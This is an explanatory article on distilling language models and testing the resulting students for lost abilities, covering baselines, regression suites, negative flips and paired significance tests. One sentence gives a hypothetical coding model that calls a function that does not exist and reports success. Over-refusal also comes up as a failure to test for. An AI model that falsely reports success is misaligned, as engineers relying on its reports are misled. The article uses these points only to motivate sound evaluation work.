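# Testing a distilled language model for what it lost as well as what it gained

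## Distillation, students and regressions

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers of large language models use it to transfer a big model's abilities to a smaller, cheaper one. They also use it to combine the skills of several specialists, models trained to be strong in a single domain such as mathematics, code or tool use, into one model. They usually target a particular skill and can usually show that it improved. Other tests are needed to find out whether the student still holds a conversation, refuses dangerous requests and completes long tasks as well as before. A decline in any of these is a regression, the engineering term for behaviour that was acceptable before an update and is worse after it.

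### From pre-training to distillation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine those probabilities. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a guide from an AI company, divides training into three stages. Pre-training on a vast amount of text gives the model language, broad reasoning and knowledge of the world. Mid-training adds knowledge of a domain, such as medical databases or a firm's own documents. Post-training brings out the behaviour people want from an assistant, such as following instructions. Its two standard methods are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and a grader rewards the good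 ones. Distillation can follow either pattern.

In off-policy distillation, the teacher answers a large set of prompts, and the student learns to predict those answers token by token. This requires nothing from the teacher except its text. However, the student only practises continuing good answers. In use it must continue its own, mistakes included, and an early mistake can lead it into text unlike anything it trained on. Thinking Machines compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites a worst-case result from older work on imitation learning. If the imitator errs at a small rate ε in the situations its expert visits, its extra loss relative to the expert over T steps can grow in proportion to εT².

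On-policy distillation turns this round. The student writes the answer, and the teacher, without writing anything, assigns its own probability to each token that the student chose. The student therefore gets its corrections at the places it actually reaches. Most versions work by shrinking a quantity called the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write $p$ for the student's probabilities over the next token at some point in its answer, and $q$ for the teacher's at the same point. Then

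$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{v}p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

In words: for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, take the logarithm of the student's probability divided by the teacher's, weight it by the student's probability, and add up the results. The sum is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with student probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and teacher probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. With natural logarithms the divergence comes to about 1.19. The first token, which the student favours and the teacher does not, adds about 1.36, and the other two, which the teacher rates higher than the student does, take off about 0.17 between them. (In the forward version the teacher's probabilities do the weighting, so the heaviest penalty falls on a student that neglects something the teacher would often write.)

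Computing the whole sum at every position takes a lot of memory. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, describe two methods that use less. One restricts the sum to the few tokens that the student finds most likely. The other, which is the most common in practice, computes $\log p-\log q$ only for the token the student drew, which equals the full sum on average. Training makes that token less likely when this number is positive and more likely when it is negative. Song and Zheng point out that making a bad token less likely does not identify a good one, so this method does little to directly promote a token that the teacher prefers but the student almost never writes.

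Thinking Machines illustrates the scoring with a benchmark question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because the ice melts. The student, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters (weights), treated the question as arithmetic and got it wrong. When the teacher, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored that answer, it heavily penalized the tokens that opened the misleading phrases. The final answer received no penalty, even though it was wrong, because it was predictable from the preceding text. The penalty therefore measures disagreement with the teacher at a given point in the text rather than error.

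Self-distillation does not need a second model. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use the same model as teacher and student. The teacher sees the question and a worked demonstration, the student sees only the question, and training moves the student's outputs towards the teacher's. The model can learn from itself because the demonstration greatly improves its answers. On a set of tool-use problems, it solved 42% without a demonstration and 100% with the right one. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the term more broadly, also counting an earlier version of the model as a self-teacher.

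None of this is a niche technique any longer. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek replaced an entire reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation, and Song and Zheng put the number of specialists feeding that one student at more than ten. Cost is a large part of the appeal. Thinking Machines cites figures from the developers of Qwen3, who raised an 8-billion-parameter model to 74.4% on a competition mathematics test with 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning reached 67.6% and took 17,920. (The comparison leaves out the cost of building the teacher.)

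### Why a new skill can damage an old one

A model uses the same weights for everything it does, so an update that makes a correct algebra step more likely also changes weights that affect the tone of a chat reply or the wording of a refusal. The change may be harmless or even helpful, but the training objective does not prevent harm. The divergence above is an average over the training prompts, so if those are all mathematics problems, no term in it grows when the model becomes ruder, more gullible, or worse at reading a long contract.

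Researchers call the resulting damage catastrophic forgetting, a term from the study of networks that learn one task after another. There it means that training on new data degrades knowledge acquired earlier. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) argue in *CapTrack* that this definition is too narrow for language models, and they count any systematic drift that harms a model's capabilities, its default behaviour or its reliability in carrying out instructions. The wider definition is more useful here because a student may keep all its factual knowledge and still become unpleasant to talk to. Developers often meet this problem when they combine skills, and the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse.

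In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training in almost thirty combinations, several of them students distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They found mostly low to moderate forgetting, so "catastrophic" overstates the typical case. They also caution that when a model loses an answer, the knowledge may still be in its weights, and the model may only have stopped producing it when asked in the usual way.

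On-policy methods, which train the student on text it was already inclined to write, can reduce forgetting but don't reliably prevent it. Shenfeld and colleagues found that self-distillation let a model keep earlier skills that ordinary fine-tuning eroded. However, *iSDFT* (2026) cites later work in which forgetting increased under on-policy training, and concludes that on-policy supervision alone need not preserve what a model could do before. Distilled models therefore still need to be tested for regressions, whichever method is used.

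### Three baselines

To say that a student got worse is to compare it with something, and there are three candidates.

The teacher is the natural baseline if the student is to stand in for a larger model. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) takes this view, and argues that a matching headline score doesn't show whether the student kept the teacher's calibration, refusal boundaries and ability to recover from its own errors. Comparing the student with the teacher measures how much failed to carry over, but not what training destroyed, because a small student may never have had the behaviour at all. In Hugging Face's *Unlocking On-Policy Distillation for Any Model Family* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter student learned an arithmetic game from a 4-billion-parameter teacher that scored 0.71. The student's score rose by 0.57, from 0.08 to 0.65, but remained 0.06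 below the teacher's.

That other comparison is with the starting checkpoint, the student's own weights just before distillation began. It isolates the effect of the training, so it is the baseline for any claim that something was lost. Thede and colleagues use it, as do Harmon and colleagues. Hugging Face concludes from its game that the teacher's ability effectively caps the student's, but a better teacher doesn't guarantee that the student will improve, or even keep the ability it started with. Li and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model that had already improved through reinforcement learning and distilled into it a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family that scored slightly higher. The student fell back to roughly where it had been before the reinforcement learning. Distilling from an older, much weaker version of itself produced almost the same decline.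 Li and colleagues explain that the two teachers gave nearly identical training signals on the text this student wrote, so the larger one's advantage wasn't passed on. The result covers one student and one family of models, so it shows that this kind of decline can happen but not how often it does.

Users care about the predecessor, the model the student will replace, rather than either of these models. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) explain in *MUSCLE* that people form a mental picture of what they can trust a model with, and an update that breaks a case that used to work forces them to revise it, even if the new model is better on average. They also suggest that even a change from one wrong answer to another matters, since users learn to work around familiar mistakes. Their experiments cover small task-specific add-ons to base models, not distilled students, but the reasoning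 applies to any replacement.

The three comparisons can easily disagree. Here is an invented student, with scores in per cent and higher scores better:

| Test | Teacher | Starting checkpoint | Predecessor | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems solved | 88 | 52 | 61 | 79 |
| Instructions followed | 90 | 78 | 86 | 82 |
| Harmless requests answered | 98 | 91 | 97 | 93 |
| Agent tasks completed | 71 | 40 | 55 | 58 |

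The student scores below its teacher and above its starting checkpoint on every test. Compared with the predecessor, it gains 18 points in mathematics and 3 on agent tasks, and loses 4 points on each of the other two tests. Whether it regressed therefore depends on the baseline. A developer could truthfully report that distillation lowered none of the student's scores on these tests, while users found that the new model ignored their instructions more often than the predecessor did. Both can be true because the starting checkpoint was a newer model that had barely begun post-training, while the predecessor had completed it, so the starting checkpoint was easier to beat at following instructions.

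If a team continues training the model it has in service, the starting checkpoint is also the predecessor, so two of the baselines are the same. Thinking Machines damaged a model's instruction following by training it on company documents, then used the earlier version as the teacher to repair it. When there are several specialist teachers, each domain has a different one. A mathematics specialist may be poor at conversation, so a student that matches it at chat may be poor at chat too.

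### What gets tested, and with what

Five kinds of behaviour matter most when a distilled student goes into general use. Chat covers following instructions, keeping to a requested format and staying consistent over several turns. Safety means declining harmful requests without also declining harmless ones (over-refusal). A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Long-context ability means finding and using information in a very long input, such as a contract or a large body of code. Reliability as an agent means succeeding at the same task every time, even when the task requires using tools and taking many steps.

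Every score for these behaviours depends on the test harness, meaning the prompts, sampling settings, token limits, tools and graders. Sheng and Lu (2026) describe theirs in detail in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, which compares successive releases of open models. At least one of these, the Qwen3 model, came out of a distillation pipeline. Each model always generated its most probable next token, with a limit of 1,024 tokens for a grade-school mathematics problem and 2,048 for a harder one. Its programs had five seconds to pass the benchmark's own tests. The programming scores were lower than the developers' published figures, but this matters little for the comparison because Sheng and Lu tested both versions under the same conditions.

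It would matter a good deal if the test conditions differed between versions or suited one better. An answer that hits the token limit breaks off and counts as wrong, so Sheng and Lu left such answers out. Li and colleagues allowed 31,744 tokens for competition problems. A student that has learned from its teacher to reason at length could do well under that limit and look badly damaged under one of 2,048, with the same weights. Grading can also produce misleading results. Harmon and colleagues found that models with heavy extra training on code (not distilled models) would answer a question about an American president and then continue into program code, often with further answers embedded in it, which made the real answer hard to extract. A few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. Without them, an automatic grader could record a fact as forgotten when the model had given it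 but failed to stop there.

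## Choosing what a regression suite should test

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests for behaviour that an update should leave intact. No team can test everything a model does, and a loss outside the chosen tests will go unnoticed. Wang proposes a way to choose tests for distilled models. Wang ran no experiments and supports the proposal with argument and examples from other people's research.

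### The retention assumption

Distillation papers usually claim success by showing that the student scores about as well as the teacher on one main measure, such as accuracy or the share of tasks completed. Write $T$ for the teacher, $S$ for the student, $m$ for the main measure, and $c$ for some other capability that matters in use, such as calibration. Readers then tend to take a further step, which Wang calls the retention assumption:

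$$m(S)\approx m(T)\;\Longrightarrow\;c(S)\approx c(T)$$

Two models with equal scores may not be equally useful. Two coding models may each fix 80 bugs out of 100. On the other 20, one reports that it cannot find the fault, while the other calls a function that doesn't exist and reports success. An engineer would much rather work with the first.

Wang describes distillation as a "lossy projection". A projection keeps some coordinates of an object and drops the rest, as a shadow keeps an outline and drops the depth. Let $\Phi(M,x)$ list everything worth observing when model $M$ receives input $x$: its answer, its confidence, the tools it called, whether it refused. Training and evaluation cover only part of that list, and $P_A$ is the operation that keeps this part. Then

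$$P_A\Phi(S,x)\approx P_A\Phi(T,x)\quad\text{does not imply}\quad\Phi(S,x)\approx\Phi(T,x)$$

This shows that a student can match its teacher's score and still have lost something, but not that this usually happens. As evidence that it does happen, Wang cites work by Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025) on distilled models of code. They rewrote inputs in ways that shouldn't change the result and compared students with their teachers. Students with good conventional accuracy behaved differently from their teachers in up to 62% of cases, and under adversarial attack their performance dropped by up to 285% more than their teachers' did. Both figures are the worst cases found, not averages.

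Wang agrees with the objection that distillation is lossy by design, since its purpose is to produce a smaller and cheaper model, but replies that developers who expect losses should say which ones. This answers the objection, but it reduces Wang's position to a demand about reporting rather than a criticism of distillation. Wang also concedes that the main score may be enough for a narrow, low-risk task with predictable inputs.

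Wang's appendix, a checklist of 50 works, doesn't establish the stronger claim that most distillation research never states what the student loses beyond the main score. Wang says that the checklist is not a systematic meta-analysis. It labels each work by the kind of evidence the work offers, but gives no totals and doesn't record which papers left losses out. Only two of the 50 labels mention retention, but many of the other works study a particular loss, and several are not about distillation, including the original proposal for model cards and a well-known paper on chain-of-thought prompting. The checklist does show that researchers already have ways to measure many kinds of loss. To support "most", someone would have to sample ordinary distillation papers and count how many state such losses.

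### Measuring what the main score misses

Wang calls a difference between teacher and student outside the main measure an off-metric loss, and defines it as

$$\Delta_c(T,S;\mathcal{D}_c)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_c}\big[d_c\big(\phi_c(T,x),\,\phi_c(S,x)\big)\big]$$

Here $c$ is the capability, $\mathcal{D}_c$ is a set of inputs where it matters, $\phi_c$ is something an evaluator can observe about it, and $d_c$ measures how far apart two observations are. The loss is the average distance over those inputs.

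Suppose the capability is refusing the right requests, and the inputs are 200 borderline requests. Let $\phi_c$ be 1 when a model refuses and 0 when it answers, and let $d_c$ be the absolute difference between the two models' values. If the models disagree on 30 requests, the loss is 30/200, or 0.15. If each model refuses 15 requests that the other answers, their refusal rates are identical, and comparing the rates would miss these disagreements.

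The same formula measures a regression if the starting checkpoint replaces the teacher. But it doesn't distinguish improvements from harmful changes, so a student that stops refusing 30 harmless requests gets the same 0.15 as one that starts answering 30 dangerous ones. This supports the objection that some differences from the teacher are corrections. Wang responds by classifying differences as harmful, acceptable, unmeasured or intended. That is sensible, but an evaluator must know which requests deserve a refusal to do it. An evaluator who knows this can mark both models against the right answers, so agreement with the teacher matters much less than the definition suggests.

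Wang sorts the possible losses into nine groups:

| Loss | What may survive | What may go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive distribution | The top answer | The probabilities of alternative answers |
| Internal representation | Similar outputs | Internal structure and the invariances it supports |
| Capability boundary | Average accuracy | Performance on unusual inputs, under attack, or for some groups |
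| Privacy and memorization | Usefulness | Protection against leaking training data |
| Calibration and abstention | Correct answers | Reliable confidence, and knowing when not to answer |
| Process stability | A plausible final answer | Self-checking and recovery from the student's own errors |
| Grounding | Factual-looking text | Choice of evidence and accurate citation |
| Safety boundary | The style of a refusal | Resistance to manipulation, and answers to harmless requests |
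| Diversity | Common patterns | Rare cases and minority classes |

Another objection is that the teacher may be a black box. A developer who buys its answers through an online service may see only text, with no probabilities. Wang replies that the developer can still sample several answers to each question and record what the teacher refuses and which tools it uses. This works for behaviour that users can see but works poorly for the predictive distribution, because it takes thousands of samples to estimate the probability of a continuation that the teacher writes once in a thousand attempts. The objection matters less for regressions, since the developer normally has the starting checkpoint and can measure whatever it likes.

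Wang's table has no row for instruction following or long inputs, although the paper suggests long-context tests for students that run on a user's own device. Thede and colleagues compared thirteen earlier studies of forgetting and found that none had tested tool use, consistency over several turns or long-context handling. An evaluator who used only the usual tests from the literature would therefore leave out much of what a general assistant does.

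### The Distillation Loss Statement

Wang proposes that every distilled model come with a short statement of eight items. The last column of the table below gives example entries for an invented student, an 8-billion-parameter general assistant that a company distilled from a larger coding specialist.

| Item | What the developer states | Entry for the coding student |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | The intended use and its conditions | Answers engineers' questions and fixes bugs; a person reviews every change |
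| Primary metric | The score behind the claim of success | Share of bug fixes that pass the tests |
| Critical off-metric capabilities | What else matters in this use | Instructions, refusals, calibration, long files, consistency between runs |
| Preservation targets | The teacher's signals that stand for those capabilities | Its refusals, tool logs and stated confidence |
| Stress distributions | The difficult cases for testing them | Borderline security requests, vague bug reports, very long inputs |
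| Observed or unmeasured losses | Where the student differs, and what nobody measured | Refuses more harmless security requests; no tests outside English |
| Accepted losses or intended divergences | Which differences are tolerable or deliberate, and why | Shorter explanations, which the engineers asked for |
| Deployment implication | What users should conclude | Unsuitable for customers, or for use without review |

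The obvious objections are that the statement takes too much work and that different teams will measure different things. Wang answers that the statement should standardize the question and leave the answer to context, because a calibration gap that is harmless in a toy classifier could be serious in a medical assistant. This reply is persuasive about inconsistency but only partly answers the objection about work. Admitting that nobody tested the model outside English takes one sentence, but repeated agent runs can take days of computing. Incentives are also a problem, since the people who want to release the model decide which capabilities are critical and which losses are acceptable. Setting the acceptable loss before seeing any results would remove some of that freedom.

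### A suite for the coding student

Wang's formula requires four choices for each capability. For the coding student, with the starting checkpoint as the baseline, a team might make them like this:

| Capability | Observable | Test distribution | Discrepancy measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat: keeping to instructions over several turns | Whether each reply obeys every instruction still in force | Everyday conversations without code, and coding chats in which the user sets a format early on | Share of conversations that the starting checkpoint handled correctly and the student did not |
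| Safety: refusing the right requests | Declined, partly answered or answered | Pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as stealing passwords and testing a login page | Change in refusal rate, reported separately for each half |
| Calibration: knowing when a fix is doubtful | Stated chance that the fix will pass, and whether it did | Easy and hard bugs, bugs with missing information, and general-knowledge questions | Change in Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome |
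| Long context: finding what matters | Whether the answer identifies the right function or clause | The same questions inside 4,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of code or contracts | Change in accuracy at each length |
| Agent reliability: succeeding every time | The state of the code afterwards: tests pass and nothing else has changed | Real bugs from the company's records, each attempted several times from a clean copy | Change in the share of tasks that succeed on every attempt |

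Much of this suite tests abilities unrelated to code, because the training objective does not protect abilities missing from the distillation data. But tests of unrelated abilities are not enough on their own. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) describes an experiment in continual learning, not distillation, in which a model learned from a stream of claims, some of them false, and rolled back an update if its answers to questions about unrelated facts got worse. With a simulated judge that was right 60% of the time, falsehoods made up 22.0% of the claims learned with the regression test and 22.2% without it, but the test reduced the learning of genuine new facts from 0.60 to 0.46. A lie about one fact barely affected the answers about others, so the test blocked good and bad updates alike. The paper suggests that questions close to each new claim might work better, but reports no test of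 this. For the coding student, close tests might include older programming languages and explaining code to a beginner.

The paired security requests follow advice in Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Anthropic's developers wanted their assistant, Claude, to search the web when it needed to, and found that they also had to test questions it should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. A suite that rewards only searching can produce a model that searches for everything. Similarly, a suite containing only dangerous requests would give full marks to a student that refused everything.

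Wang would have a coding student preserve the teacher's debugging process, including its tool use and recovery from failed attempts. Anthropic advises grading what an agent produced rather than the steps it took, because agents often find valid approaches the test's designers did not foresee. Anthropic's advice is the better default for a regression suite, since a student that reaches a working fix in a new way has lost nothing the engineer cares about. The steps still help to explain a failure, and they matter in their own right if the agent deleted files or ran up a large bill.

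A team doesn't have to write all its tests from scratch. Thede and colleagues built their suite, CapTrack, from about 19,300 items in 28 existing benchmarks. They divided its measures into what a model can do under ideal prompting, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions. One benchmark can measure all three. GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, tests whether the answer is right, whether the model answers instead of refusing, and, when the prompt specifies an output format, whether a program can read the result. The suite's breadth helped show that an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal text had gained slightly on standard tests of knowledge and instruction following but lost 16.4% on a measure of robustness across languages. CapTrack's published experiments cover supervised fine-tuning and preference training, not distillation.

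Thede and colleagues report each change as a percentage of the original score and group the changes into five bands, from "none" (a loss under 1%) to "catastrophic" (over 20%). This makes different tests comparable, but it exaggerates changes in low scores. For example, a fall from 5% to 3.9% counts as catastrophic, as does a fall from 90% to 71%.

### Tests that start low and tests that start high

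Developers also need capability tests, which check whether distillation taught the student anything. Anthropic recommends that these cover tasks the agent struggles with, so that the pass rate starts low and has room to improve. Regression tests should have a pass rate near 100%, because they check whether the agent can still do what it used to do. Once an agent reliably passes a capability test, developers can move that test into the regression suite. The coding student might start at 12% on fixing bugs that span several repositories and at 98% on writing commit messages in the company's format, and only a fall in the second rate would suggest that something had broken.

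Admitting a task to the regression suite after a single success can make an unchanged model appear to regress. Suppose a model solves each of 100 tasks three times out of four, and a team admits each task after one success. The model's next run will score about 75%, which looks like a large drop from 100%. Running the starting checkpoint several times on each candidate task avoids this. Not every measure has a baseline near 100%. A Brier score is not a pass rate, and a long-context test may start at 60%, so the only sensible reference for these is the starting checkpoint's own result.

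The graders need testing as well. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for agents. One grader had marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…", and some task descriptions were ambiguous. After researchers fixed these faults and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, it scored 95%. If a student learned from its teacher to round its answers, a grader like this could lower its arithmetic scores even if its arithmetic had not become worse.

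Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. That is enough early in an agent's development, when most changes have large effects. A regression in a mature model may be much smaller, and detecting it takes more tasks. Incidents in live use are a steady source of them. Anthropic's *continuous evals in ci*, a training page on automated testing, describes a process in which the team responsible for each incident writes a test for it that stays in the suite permanently.

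### Quick tests, slow tests and hidden items

A training run may save dozens of checkpoints, and no team will run every agent task five times on each, so teams usually divide the suite into quick and slow tests. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) used 100 questions from each of six benchmarks to compare twelve models before and after fine-tuning. On average, scores rose on three benchmarks, barely changed on a fourth, and fell on arithmetic. Even a quick suite should therefore report each behaviour separately. With 100 questions, one changed answer moves a score by a percentage point, so a quick test can detect a collapse but is poor at detecting a slight decline.

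For the coding student, the quick set might contain short instruction-following tasks, paired security requests and a few long documents. The full range of input lengths, the repeated agent runs and the human raters can wait until there is a release candidate. Changes other than retraining should also trigger tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a frozen suite with the same graders whenever the model, the prompt templates or the underlying documents change. The aim is to catch new factual errors or weakened refusals, not to require identical wording. Anthropic warns that automated tests can create false confidence if they don't resemble real use, and also recommends reading transcripts and monitoring the live system.

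Some test items should be kept out of the training data. *Selective Latent Thinking* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to replace parts of its written reasoning with compact internal vectors, and measures how much each replacement damages the text that follows. On examples the model had already trained on, the damage was practically zero because the model reproduced the text from memory, so the paper measures damage on 20,000 examples kept out of training. Similarly, if the prompts sent to the teacher during distillation include questions from a public benchmark, the student may recite the answers and pass even though its general ability has declined.

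Even when test items are kept out of training, their scores can become biased because developers may use them to decide which checkpoint to keep. Imagine ten checkpoints that would each pass 90% of tasks in the long run. On a 100-task test with independent errors, the best of the ten will score about 94% on average, by luck. A developer who keeps that checkpoint and reports its score will overstate its quality by about four points on average, and could miss a real loss of the same size. A separate sealed set avoids this bias if the team runs it only once, after choosing a checkpoint. If a bad result sends the team back to training, the sealed set has influenced the model too, and the next candidate needs fresh items.

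### Two published checks

Published papers often check for forgetting much more briefly. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled Qwen3 models on a single game, in which the player sees three numbers and proposes other triples to discover a hidden rule. The training data came from 1,600 games, or 72,000 teacher turns. In most versions, the teacher had a prompt telling it to try the opposite of its previous proposal, and the student learned to do so without the prompt. They checked for forgetting with one run of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 91.9% to 89.9% after learning from its own prompted output, and to 93.7% or 93.3% after learning from a 32-billion-parameter teacher. The 32-billion-parameter model went from 93.0% to 93.2% after learning from its own prompted output.

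These changes are small, which is evidence against a general collapse in arithmetic. But Jhaveri and colleagues did not expect training on a multi-turn game to affect single-turn mathematics, so they chose a test that the students were likely to pass. A more natural worry is that a model trained to try opposites becomes too ready to change its answers. The researchers came close to testing this by telling the smaller student when its answer to a competition problem was wrong and letting it try again. It eventually solved 60% of the problems, against 33% for the original model. But they never told it that a correct answer was wrong, so the experiment could not show whether the student would abandon a correct answer because a user objected. The GSM8K run also could not detect changes in refusals, calibration or long-context use.

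Xie and colleagues used three multiple-choice benchmarks and found much worse damage, in a rival system called CoLaR. It compresses its reasoning into internal vectors, a method related to distillation, though CoLaR is not a student imitating a separate teacher in the usual sense. All three tests have a chance score of 25%:

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B before this training | 46.07 | 37.63 | 61.64 |
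| CoLaR | 25.44 | 32.34 | 50.80 |
| Xie and colleagues' own model | 42.26 | 38.48 | 61.93 |

On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, CoLaR did no better than guessing. Xie and colleagues conclude that its general knowledge is gone rather than degraded. That is hard to accept, because the model still scored above chance on science questions and well above chance on choosing sensible endings to passages. It may have lost the ability to answer in the format MMLU requires while keeping some of the knowledge. Asking the same questions in open-ended form, or with a few worked examples, would help show which explanation is right.

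Xie and colleagues blame CoLaR's uniform compression, and their own model, which compresses more selectively, did keep most of its score. But the comparison doesn't include the same Llama model after ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, so it can't show how much of the damage came from compression and how much from narrow training. All three tests are also multiple choice, so a model could pass all of them and still ignore a user's instructions or lose track of a conversation.

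## Telling a real loss from noise

On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter student that Jhaveri and colleagues trained on its own output scored two points lower than before, a difference of about 26 problems out of 1,319. It may have lost the ability to solve those problems, or many answers may have changed in both directions, more or less at random, with about 26 more becoming wrong than becoming right. The two scores fit either explanation, so an evaluator needs both models' results on every problem to choose between them.

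### Negative flips

When two models answer the same items, each item falls into one of four groups. A negative flip is an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. Here is an invented result for a student and its starting checkpoint on 1,000 items:

| | Student right | Student wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint right | 760 | 60 | 820 |
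| Starting checkpoint wrong | 70 | 110 | 180 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

The student's score is one point higher, but 130 results changed, and 60 of them changed for the worse.

The measure comes from image classification, where Yan and colleagues tried to improve a classifier without losing labels it already got right. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), from the same field, notes that flips are most likely when an update adds new categories. Xie, Lai and colleagues brought the measure to language in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021). They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to classify text, then replaced it with other models. On one task, a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 points but produced negative flips on 2.82% of items, eight times the gain. Retraining the same model with only a different random seed produced negative flips on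 2.3% to 4.2% of items across four tasks.

A generated summary can't be marked right or wrong as a classification can, so Echterhoff and colleagues score each model's text against a reference and count a negative flip whenever the new model's score is lower. They tested this on dialogue summaries with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with the reference. From Llama 1 to Llama 2, the average score barely changed (32.06 to 32.28), but 49% of the summaries counted as negative flips. Two equally good models would produce a similar figure, because their scores would rarely tie and each would score lower about half the time. The rate therefore means little without the average size of the drops, which Echterhoff and colleagues also report.

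*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) shows that a compressed model can match the original's score while getting different items right. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between models and versions compressed by storing the weights less precisely, not by distillation. The typical score change was 2.2 points, while the typical share of items that flipped between right and wrong, which Singh calls churn, was 12%. In 145 comparisons the two scores were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different items right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, the compressed model got 34 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly, and answered 34 correctly that the original had got wrong.

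### Two ways to state the flip rate

Researchers calculate the rate of negative flips in two ways. Xie and colleagues and Echterhoff and colleagues divide the number of negative flips by the total number of items, which gives 60/1,000, or 6.0%, in the example. This is the share of all requests that got worse. Sheng and Lu divide by the number of items that the old model got right, which gives 60/820, or 7.3%. This is the chance that something that used to work has stopped working, which is closer to what a returning user wants to know.

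The two rates are close here because the starting checkpoint was usually right, but they can differ widely for a weak model. Sheng and Lu compared two versions of Mistral on a hard mathematics test of 5,000 problems. The old version answered 449 correctly, and the new one got 248 of those wrong. That is a flip rate of 55.2% by their definition, but only about 5% of all the problems, and the new version's accuracy still rose by 1.8 points. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the denominator and the old model's accuracy are reported with it.

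### Testing the difference

The 870 items on which the two models agree cannot show which model is better. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the items that flipped. If the student is neither better nor worse overall, a flip is equally likely to go either way. With $b$ negative flips and $c$ positive ones, the test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(60-70)^2}{60+70}\approx 0.77$$

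The p-value is about 0.38, so an imbalance at least this large would occur about 38% of the time if the two directions were equally likely. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so this result doesn't show that the student's accuracy rose or fell.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends an exact, one-sided version for finding regressions. It treats each flip as a fair coin toss and computes the probability that at least $b$ of the $b+c$ tosses would be negative. For 60 negative flips out of 130, that probability is about 83%, so there is no sign of a decline.

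An interval is more informative than a p-value because it shows how large a loss the data still allow. For $N$ items, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{b+c}{N}-\left(\frac{b-c}{N}\right)^2\right]}=\sqrt{\frac{0.13-0.0001}{1000}}\approx 1.14\text{ points}$$

An evaluator who had only the two scores would have to treat them as results from separate sets of questions:

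$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{unpaired}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.82\times0.18}{1000}+\frac{0.83\times0.17}{1000}}\approx 1.70\text{ points}$$

The paired standard error is smaller because a hard item tends to be hard for both models, so its difficulty cancels out. The unpaired analysis would need more than twice as many items to match it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the paired version wherever feasible. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed one-point gain, from about −1.2 to +3.2 points.

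In the GSM8K case, a drop of 26 problems gives a p-value of about 0.08 if the evaluator has only the two scores. If the evaluator also knew that 43 answers had gone from right to wrong and 17 from wrong to right, McNemar's test would give a p-value below 0.001. Getting these counts requires no additional model runs, but the results must be saved so that they can be matched by problem. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of reasoning and tool use, kept the results for 5,000 instances under each condition but did not link them across conditions, so it could not use McNemar's test and compared three run-level averages instead.

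### How large a loss is acceptable?

A small test can miss a large drop in ability, so finding "no significant drop" doesn't show that a new model kept the old one's abilities, though developers often conclude that it does. Suppose that on a 50-item test, the new model misses five items the old one got right and gets right two items the old one missed. Its score falls by six points, and the exact two-sided p-value is 0.45, so the drop is far from significant. But the 95% interval for the change runs from about −16 to +4 points, so the test can't rule out a drop of as much as 16 points.

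A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the student has a meaningful loss unless the data rule this out. The evaluator first fixes a margin, the smallest loss that would count as meaningful. The student passes if the whole interval for its change in accuracy lies above minus the margin. In the 1,000-item example, the lower end of the interval is −1.2 points, so the student passes with a 2-point margin but would fail with a 1-point margin. An unpaired analysis of the same answers puts the lower end at −2.3, so the student would fail with the 2-point margin as well.

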